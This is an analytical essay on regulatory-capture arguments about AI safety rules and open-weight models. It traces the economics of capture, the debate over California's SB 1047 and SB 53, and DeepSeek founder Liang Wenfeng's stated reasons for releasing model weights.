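# Why Western arguments about regulatory capture suit China's open-weight AI strategy

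## Open weights, regulatory capture and how to judge motives

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Since 2023, some Western developers, investors and scientists have argued that AI safety rules would protect the companies that sell closed models and shut out their open-weight competitors. This claim, the capture argument for short, takes its name from regulatory capture, economists' term for the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it should restrain.

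Chinese companies now release many of the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government presents open source as a service to the world. In 2026, Chinese state media began to quote the Western argument about regulatory capture directly. A company that gives its models away clearly stands to gain if that argument succeeds, but this does not show that the company is insincere, much less that the argument is false.

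### What a developer gives away

Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. In training, a computer adjusts billions of them until the outputs improve. The finished weights capture what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the product of that spending.

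A user who has the weights and some code to run them can install the model on private computers and keep sensitive data there. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for example in a minority language or in legal drafting, and then share the altered copy. Fine-tuning can also remove guardrails, the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Filters that run on a developer's servers are not included with downloaded weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, that even fine-tuning without harmful intent can weaken guardrails. They add that the largest models need so much computing power that the concern is mainly misuse by well-resourced groups. Ordinary users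 often use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a fix. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models. Safety rules might therefore burden open models in particular, since only the operator of a closed service can fully meet a duty to monitor users or recall a dangerous model. A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but if it later decides against openness, it can only withhold the weights of future models.

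Open source is an older and stricter idea than open weights. In software, it means code released for anyone to use and change. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, requires the code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that when the initiative turned to AI, nobody had a clear answer to what that form was. The definition requires weights to come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. Most well-known releases don't meet this standard. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came with restrictive licences and without training code. The initiative uses the word "openwashing" for calling such systems open source.

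Even so, people in China and the West use the looser sense. Chan (2026) treats "open source" and "open weight" as equivalents in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, an explainer for the Brookings Institution. The difference matters when judging motives, because a company can publish its weights and earn a reputation for openness while keeping its data and training methods private.

### The companies on each side

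DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, one of which ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena in August 2025. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM series. The main American sellers of closed models are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), though OpenAI also released two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since 2019.

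In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models led open-weight models by less than a year. By late July Chan judged Moonshot's new Kimi K3 almost as good as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimated roughly that Chinese models offer "something like 90%" of American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Whatever the exact figure, a cheap near-equivalent threatens the fees that OpenAI and Anthropic count on to recover their spending on data centres and training. Both sides of the argument over safety rules therefore have a large financial stake in it.

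### Stigler's theory of regulation

The modern economics of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the University of Chicago economist Stigler, which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no firm can, and an industry may want four things from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Because subsidies draw in new firms that share them, an industry with enough political strength will seek to control entry. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

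The public tolerates regulatory capture because the gains go to a few firms that organise to get them, while the losses are spread across many people who barely notice.

Stigler's most detailed case concerned an incumbent (a company or industry already in the lead) facing a new technology. In the 1920s and 1930s trucks began to take freight from the railroads, and the states set limits on truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 7,000 pounds of payload if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 if it served only one. Stigler tested whether the limits in 48 states followed economic and public interests. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads carried goods over long distances and so trucks threatened them less, and where the roads were better. Together, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation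 in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Heavy trucks do damage poor roads, so a weight limit could protect both the public's roads and the railroads' business.

Later economists moderated the theory. Stigler "overclaims" in that most famous line, according to an anniversary essay in ProMarket. Sam Peltzman kept the main insight in a less absolute form. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts, he pointed out that rules with real benefits for health or safety can still favour large firms. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can bear the expense more easily than small innovators. This milder version is more useful for AI, where few people deny that some of the dangers are real. Stigler's own data also show that politics doesn't always favour the biggest firms. Under the American oil import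 quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

Capture can also work by keeping rules weak. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This covers lobbying that removes a rule as well as lobbying for a rule that burdens rivals. Most of the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 feared that industry influence would leave the United States with weak rules or none, which is close to the reverse of the capture argument. Most also thought that capture had not yet happened. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews are evidence of what policy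 specialists feared, but little evidence of how common each kind of capture is.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. "Regulation stifles innovation" was among the narratives that most often accompanied them. The study shows that a warning about the harm done by regulation can itself be a tool of capture, though Birhane and colleagues say it does not measure how much capture occurs.

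### Bootleggers and Baptists, for a rule and against it

Stigler's theory did not explain why politicians defend rules in moral terms if those rules serve private interests. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. His model was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers supported them because they shut legal competitors for a day, and provided politicians with resources.

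The two groups want different things from the text of the law. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), observed that bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but never one on Sunday drinking, since they "want to limit competition, not intake". The details of a rule are therefore a better guide to who gains than its stated purpose. The signs Yandle found suspicious include stricter limits for new plants than for old ones and requirements for a particular technology where a performance standard would do. The 1977 Clean Air Act required costly scrubbers in every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. This requirement pleased both environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal.

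*Bootleggers & Baptists* (Dudley, 2018) describes a "covert" mode, in which self-interested groups make the moral case themselves. For example, American testing laboratories argued on safety grounds that manufacturers should not certify their own electrical equipment. Dudley, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, knew of no workplace safety advocate who shared the concern.

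The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, has applied the theory to AI with safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves companies that would gain from strict rules as the bootleggers. But the same pairing can form against a rule. A scientist who needs access to weights to study how models work, or who fears that a few firms will control the technology, may oppose a licensing requirement on principle and so supply the moral case against it. A company that has built its business on free weights, or an investor with a stake in such companies, may oppose it to save money, and the company supplies the lobbyists.

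There is serious doubt about how often this happens. *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers?* (*Regulation*, 2015) argued that self-interested defenders of freedom are "as rare as unicorns", because an interest group gains more from a favour of its own than from lighter rules for everybody. Dudley found that companies which liked deregulation in general often fought the removal of particular rules. But those cases mostly involve rules or privileges that already have beneficiaries. A proposed AI rule has none yet, and the firms that would bear its cost have a strong reason to stop it. Birhane and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, were among the backers of a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman's support is hard to reconcile with the capture argument,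 because on Stigler's reasoning someone with a large stake in a leading closed-model company should welcome rules that keep rivals out.

### Telling conviction from convenience

A company's motives can only be inferred from its conduct. A company that believes in openness would keep releasing weights even when this hurts its business, for instance once its models are good enough to sell at a high price. It would also apply the same standard at home and abroad, and object to restrictions on open models whichever government imposes them. If openness is merely convenient, the company would release weights while it is behind and needs users, withhold them once it leads, and complain only about rules that help its rivals.

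Yandle gives an example of a one-sided standard from the American timber industry. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, hired biologists to search for owl habitat, but not on its own timberland. Timber prices rose, and Weyerhaeuser's profits for the first quarter of 1992 were 81% higher than a year earlier.

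Much of the available evidence is consistent with both a sincere belief in openness and opportunism. A company that trails the leaders gives up little by releasing its weights, so either motive could explain the release. Cases where principle and interest conflict are more informative, but there may be few of them. Withholding weights is ambiguous too, because a developer may think the model is dangerous. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers need more cautious release thresholds than closed ones, since they cannot correct a mistake afterwards. A company that withholds a model under a limit it published in advance, and that would apply the same limit to an unprofitable model, has not betrayed a belief in openness, though there is more reason to be suspicious if it discovers the danger just as the model becomes valuable.

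The same standard should apply to everyone in the dispute. An American company that asks for safety rules out of conviction should accept terms that hurt its own business, and the detailed provisions will show whether it does. A Western critic who warns of capture should object just as loudly when supporters of open models distort a rule in their favor, and some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed cited efforts to stretch the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act. Chinese actors should be judged individually, since a state newspaper editor's praise for open models is no evidence of what an engineer at DeepSeek believes.

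A firm, or even one person, can also support openness out of both conviction and self-interest. A founder may believe in open research, hire people who share that belief, and stay in business because free models attract customers. Competition then favors firms whose beliefs happen to be profitable. Profiting from openness therefore doesn't show that a company is insincere, but even a sincere belief might not last if openness stopped being profitable.

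None of this settles whether the capture argument is true. Wei and colleagues question whether some self-serving accusations of capture are sincere, including Andreessen Horowitz's, but such accusations can still be correct and need the same evidence as any other. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars and pundits diagnose capture far too readily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it records only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

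Even proof of capture would not be enough to condemn a rule. Later in the same volume, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, in which a regulation does the public net harm, from weak capture, in which special interests make a regulation worse than it could be but still better than none. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. To justify scrapping an AI safety rule, a critic has to show that the rule burdens open-weight developers more than closed ones, that industry influence caused this, and that the damage outweighs the safety the rule provides. If the first two are true but the safety benefit outweighs the damage, the rule needs redrafting, perhaps with lighter duties for small developers, because repealing it would leave the public worse off.

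## The Western argument that safety rules would shut out open models, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risks of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Altman also asked Congress that month to require licences for the most capable models. He told lawmakers he didn't want to slow down open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). By autumn, several prominent people who built or funded open models were accusing all three companies of stirring up fear to get rid of competitors.

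### The accusations of 2023

The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument early, in a June 2023 essay. He wrote that big AI companies should not be "allowed to achieve regulatory capture" on the basis of false claims about risk, and that open-source AI should spread without barriers. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises his plan. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, including developers of open models.

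Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, Google Brain, and once taught Altman at Stanford, spoke more bluntly in October. He told The Australian Financial Review, in remarks that Business Insider repeated, that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were spreading fear of human extinction. He mainly objected to licensing, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation (SiliconANGLE, 2023), but he said he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

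In a post on 29 October, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, said Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the people "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (quoted in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who had warned of catastrophe, were instead "giving ammunition" to lobbyists who wanted to ban open research. His distinction matches Yandle's pairing of Baptists and bootleggers. If regulation killed open-source AI, LeCun continued, a few companies "from the West Coast of the US and China" would control people's "entire digital diet" (quoted in DailyAI).

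Neither man offered much evidence of intent. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer. He said that OpenAI had been wrong to release its work openly, given how powerful AI would become, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". This explains why OpenAI kept its own models closed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the law to make other developers close theirs.

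Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published just before a British government summit on AI safety, made a milder case. The signatories, eventually more than 1,800 of them, accepted that criminals can abuse open models but pointed out that they can abuse proprietary ones too. They held that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. Signing the statement is weak evidence of motive, because its supporters had such varied interests. LeCun and Ng signed, as did three people from the French developer Mistral and one from Andreessen Horowitz, but so did the digital ministers of France and Taiwan and two critics of the industry, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute.

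Meta had a clear commercial interest in open models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* compared Meta's free Llama models with Android, Google's free phone system. It reasoned that if developers everywhere build on Llama, Meta can sell services around it. It also argued that LeCun was probably stating his own beliefs, since he could have worked anywhere, and that he may have started Meta's open strategy himself.

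### Compliance costs and duties of control

A safety rule can hurt open models by being expensive to comply with, or by imposing duties that make sense only if the developer still controls the model. Those who alleged regulatory capture in 2023 seldom distinguished between these two problems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law requires tests, an outside audit and legal work that together cost $5 million a year, regardless of the developer's size. This raises costs by 10% for a developer that spends $50 million a year on its models, but by only 0.1% for one that spends $5 billion. If the smaller developer has a million paying customers, it must charge each of them $5 more a year to recover the money, while a larger one with 100 million customers needs 5 cents from each. In Stigler's terms, this would be control over entry. An open-weight developer may not be able to raise its price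 at all, because an inference provider can download the same model and sell access to it without paying for the audit.

The example probably overstates the gap, because stronger models probably need more testing. The burden also depends on a developer's size rather than its openness, since a small closed start-up suffers from the cost while Meta barely notices it. Legislators can remove most of the problem with an exemption. If the law applies only to models that cost over $100 million to train, the small developer pays nothing, and the $5 million is less than 5% of the training bill for any developer the law covers.

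Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot monitor everyone who uses them or withdraw access, however much money it has. A law that required every developer to do either would amount to a ban on open release, for Meta as much as for a university laboratory. Exempting small firms would not protect those that build on a large company's models if that company then stopped releasing them.

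### What SB 1047 required

The argument had its first serious test in California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. In its final form, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, the bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor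 would check compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

The thresholds weakened much of the argument about cost. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the June version for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disagreed in a letter to Wiener, pointing out that many AI start-ups raise more than $100 million and would have to hire outside counsel, while big companies have "armies of lawyers". That is fair, but a company able to spend $100 million on training a single model is not a small business, even if venture capitalists call it a start-up.

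The firm also cited the wrong threshold when it warned that at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, already exceeded the bill's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. The three had used that much computing power in their original training, but that limit applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The limit for original training was more than three times as high. Mozilla (2024), writing to Wiener with the research group EleutherAI and the hosting company Hugging Face, feared that advances in computing would soon bring start-ups and universities under the law. The $100 million condition protected against that, since regulators could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount.

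The critics had a better case on duties of control, where much depended on the bill's wording. The June version defined a "full shutdown" as stopping training, stopping "a covered model", and stopping all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so a developer might have to be able to stop the model itself wherever it ran. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that nobody would build a business on a model whose developer "could pull the plug at any time". The Assembly committee's staff had read the June text the other way and told the open-source community that it could "rest easy". Their reading had some support in the text, because the bill counted even an unmodified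 copy as a derivative, and a downloaded copy is outside the developer's control. The legislature settled the dispute by adding "controlled by a developer" to the clause about the model itself, so a developer that released its weights had no duty to switch off other people's copies.

The final bill also did not require anyone to monitor users. A developer had to report a safety incident only after learning of it, and then had 72 hours to do so.

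Liability for what others did with a model was harder to remove by amendment. The developer had to take "reasonable care" that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm, and its tests had to consider later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A closed developer could rely on its filters and its control of the weights, but an open developer would, in practice, have had to show that its model was acceptable even after strangers had removed the safeguards. The legislature softened this too, replacing a vaguer duty to give "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power to fine-tune a covered model became responsible for the result. The dollar minimum was new, and Andreessen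 Horowitz had complained that the bill lacked one.

Mozilla and its partners compared the remaining duty to holding the developer of a word processor responsible for a ransom note. The comparison is weak, because a kidnapper without a word processor can use a pen, whereas the bill concerned only mass harms that the model had caused or materially enabled. If an open model really would help someone kill thousands of people, a rule that stops its release is working as intended. The more serious worry was that a cautious legal department might withhold a harmless model because it could not be sure what a court would later consider reasonable. Lofgren expected developers to respond this way. She could cite a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had advised in July 2024 against restricting open weights for the time being. The bill never took effect,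 so no one knows how large this chilling effect would have been.

### Who wanted the bill stopped

If closed-model companies had wanted SB 1047 as a barrier against open competitors, they would presumably have supported it. OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had accused by name, opposed it, as did Meta. Anthropic, the third, asked for amendments and then told the governor, in a letter quoted by Pluribus News, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author also supported it, took these positions as proof that the charge of capture was false.

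That goes a little too far. OpenAI wanted the federal government, not the states, to regulate serious AI risks, according to The Nation (2024), and a company can fight a state law on liability while hoping for a federal licence that suits it. A rule may also burden open models even if nobody designed it to. But the case that industry influence produced this bill is very weak. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. Organised industry opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, as did the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports one of their claims, that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed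 it. Under the bill as it then stood, developers could be prosecuted for perjury if they lied to the state about a model's design or tests.

Hinton and Bengio also backed the bill, and neither had a model to sell. Hinton had left Google the year before. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, was a less detached supporter. He advised Musk's xAI, and Fortune (2024) noted that his centre received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement. When critics called his equity in an AI company a conflict of interest, Hendrycks gave it up, which cost him about $20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Stanford scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote an influential article against the bill. The article did not mention that she had founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, according to a report that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

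### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The veto message, Newsom (2024), does not mention open source. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Taken at face value, this is an argument for regulating some of the small developers whom the bill's thresholds protected. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held this view and suspected the influence of wealthy donors, without direct evidence. The capture argument helped organise the opposition, but it was not the reason Newsom gave for his veto.

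A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies on disclosure. During its passage the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million for "large developers" to spare start-ups, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. The committee also asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability. California had in effect accepted the better objections to SB 1047 and still regulated, which weakens the claim that safety rules as such shut out open models.

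### How China entered the American case

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen claimed that "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". As Wladawsky-Berger (2023) summarises the reasoning, China sees AI as a tool for controlling populations and intends to spread that approach abroad, so the West should build AI as fast as it can. Andreessen was using China as an argument against regulation in general. Four months later, LeCun wrote in a post that Chinese and American companies would share control of AI if open source failed.

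Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive and China is good at espionage. In a passage that Siegler quotes, he said that if models were closed, the best ones would be available to "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", while start-ups and universities went without. ChinaTalk compared this with an article by Altman that also invoked authoritarian rivals but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that some sensitive code and training data might have to stay in the United States. Both men used the threat from China to support their own companies' business models.

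The claim took its present form during the fight over SB 1047. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that with Chinese companies catching up, this was "the worst time" for new burdens. An article in Just Security warned that Western limits on open models would let China build the foundations of the world's AI and fill them with "techno-authoritarian values". After the veto, From the New World cited Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder as a sign of how fast China was moving, and said SB 1047 would "effectively ban open source AI", which the final text would not have done.

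Stoica's prediction came true when he said it would, even though the bill had failed. In August 2025 Qwen ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a test Stoica had helped devise. Three Chinese models had already been among its top six open models a year earlier. Since this shift happened without the safety rules, the rules can't have caused it. They might still have made it faster, because a California law would have burdened Meta long before it affected a developer in Hangzhou. But the China claim has little support as a forecast of what regulation would do.

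The argument is also an odd one for anyone in China to use, because in every American version, Chinese success is the disaster that open models are supposed to prevent. A Chinese speaker has to leave that out to use the claim about regulatory capture.

### Meta and LeCun go separate ways

Meta's commitment to open models weakened in 2025. In July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this change of tone as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases. In 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, a closed model that the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* described as approaching the frontier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Zuckerberg still warned in an essay that August against concentrating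 too much control over superintelligence. The concern about risk may be real, but Meta had dismissed similar concerns when its rivals raised them, and it accepted them while it was trying to build a model good enough to sell.

LeCun was still making this argument in November 2025. On 13 November Anthropic reported that it had intervened in a large cyber-espionage campaign that used its own models for most of the work, and it attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied, in a remark quoted by The Stack, that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of ..." The charge already had support in the White House, where David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering",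 according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

Other critics also found Anthropic's report short on detail, but a weak report would not prove that the company wanted open models banned. The incident itself gives little support to either side. Keeping the model's weights secret had not prevented hackers from misusing it, but Anthropic could step in only because the model ran on its own service.

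LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and has continued to argue for open models. TechCentral.ie reports him contrasting closed American models with the many new Chinese ones that are at least open-weight. He still holds this position although Meta has moved away from it and no longer pays him, which is better evidence of conviction than anything he wrote while Meta was giving Llama away.

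## DeepSeek's reasons for openness and its rules for withholding weights

DeepSeek has the strongest claim of any Chinese developer to believe in open models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, defended them before the company was famous and again in 2026, at a private meeting with investors. DeepSeek has released the weights of all its models since R1. In December 2026, however, it published rules under which it may withhold the weights of its best models.

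### Liang's case for open models

Liang made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, and set up DeepSeek in 2023. In an interview that May, recorded in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said DeepSeek's models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer fully funded DeepSeek in its early years, so no outside investor could press it for quick returns.

Liang explained his view of openness most fully in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. DeepSeek had recently published a technique that cut the memory a model needs for part of its work to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. The interviewer asked what would stop competitors from copying it. Liang replied that when a technology is disruptive, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that OpenAI's secrecy had not kept others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's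 lasting advantage was a team that learned by doing the work.

Openness helped him build that team. Liang said that researchers enjoy seeing others take up their ideas, and that a company earns respect by contributing to open source. This mattered more at DeepSeek than at a company that outbid its rivals for famous names. The team behind its V2 model had trained entirely in China, and most of the staff were recent graduates or doctoral students. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that hiring for experience made sense only if a company had short-term goals (Fortune, 2025).

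Liang also gave a national reason for openness. He argued that Chinese technology companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions and that the country ought to become a contributor. He said "the real gap" between Chinese and American AI was "the difference between originality and imitation", not the year or two that people often cited. He wanted an ecosystem of companies building products on DeepSeek's models, and he thought Chinese chipmakers were struggling because they lacked such a technical community. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had started open and then closed, he said DeepSeek would "not change to closed source".

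The capture argument plays no part in this. Liang talked about talent, ecosystems and price, and the only government measure he complained about was the American ban on exporting advanced chips. His reasons for openness don't depend on whether anyone has proposed an AI safety law.

DeepSeek's reasons for openness were also self-interested, as its founder, Liang Wenfeng, admitted. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one, but he also said, "Open source, publishing papers, in fact, do not cost us anything." If openness cost DeepSeek nothing, its openness in 2024 is poor evidence of conviction.

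### What he told investors

In 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026) reports that it raised more than 50 billion yuan from Tencent, the battery maker CATL, Liang himself and others, and describes this as a reversal of his earlier opposition to financing. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates his long meeting with investors to 20 May. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed to 李 and 温 that it was genuine (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026).

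These remarks are better evidence than the 2024 interview because Liang was speaking to investors, not the public, and the easiest way to please them would have been to hint that DeepSeek would close its models once they were good enough. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he told them instead that the strongest models would be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing them. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) adds a more specific promise, that DeepSeek would not release a weaker version while keeping a stronger one for itself. Liang also predicted that history would abandon anyone who tried to monopolise an industry as large as AI.

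Liang told the investors that Zhipu (now Z.ai) also released open models, but that its openness felt forced, whereas for DeepSeek openness was "our original intention". He was not a neutral judge, since Zhipu is a competitor, and he offered no evidence about its motives.

Liang's claim that openness had no effect on DeepSeek's business model depended on the company limiting its profit. DeepSeek prices its hosted service so that the computers running it pay for themselves in ten months. Liang equated this with a sixfold profit, which fits equipment that lasts five years. He said openness would hurt DeepSeek if it wanted a hundredfold profit, because an outside host could download the same model and undercut it even with costs twenty times DeepSeek's.

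Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepSeek spends $1 to process a batch of work and charges $6. A less efficient inference provider that spends $8 on the same batch cannot compete. If DeepSeek raised its price to $12, that provider could charge $10 and take DeepSeek's customers. Open weights therefore cap DeepSeek's price at the cost of the most efficient outside host. A company with closed weights has no such limit until a rival builds a comparable model.

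Liang also said that customers would use almost as much if the price doubled. So DeepSeek could probably earn far more from a closed model, at least for a while. Openness costs it that income unless it would have kept prices low anyway, as Liang said it would. He recalled that many employees cheered in the company's group chat after DeepSeek cut V4's price by three-quarters. But low prices also help DeepSeek commercially by keeping outside hosts from making a profit on its models.

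### What DeepSeek gave away, and what it kept

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence that lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the model. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' legal documents, the only requirement is to keep the copyright and permission notice. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had taught R1 to reason, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The following month, it published several of the programs it used to run its models efficiently.

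Within a week, R1 had made DeepSeek's chatbot the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. DeepSeek still used the same licence for its later models, including V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026, which suggests that it was not releasing weights only to attract attention.

DeepSeek's clearest loss from openness was income from companies and government bodies that run its models on their own machines. Many Chinese organisations connected R1 to their internal systems in 2025, and under the MIT licence those that installed it themselves owed DeepSeek nothing. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes that DeepSeek's business income must come from customers who pay for the hosted service. Publishing the efficiency software was also a sacrifice, and perhaps a more revealing one, because Liang's pricing works only while outside hosts have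 much higher costs than DeepSeek, and the software helps them lower those costs.

The same choices also brought in business. Liang told investors that the hosted service needed no sales staff because users came by themselves. A famous free model gives them a good reason to come. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that R1's revenue would be about six and a half times its cost, a margin of 545%. For 2026 Liang gave a hypothetical figure of several hundred million dollars in revenue from business customers and thought a net profit might not be far off. It is hard to tell how much of this DeepSeek owes to openness and how much to having a good, cheap model.

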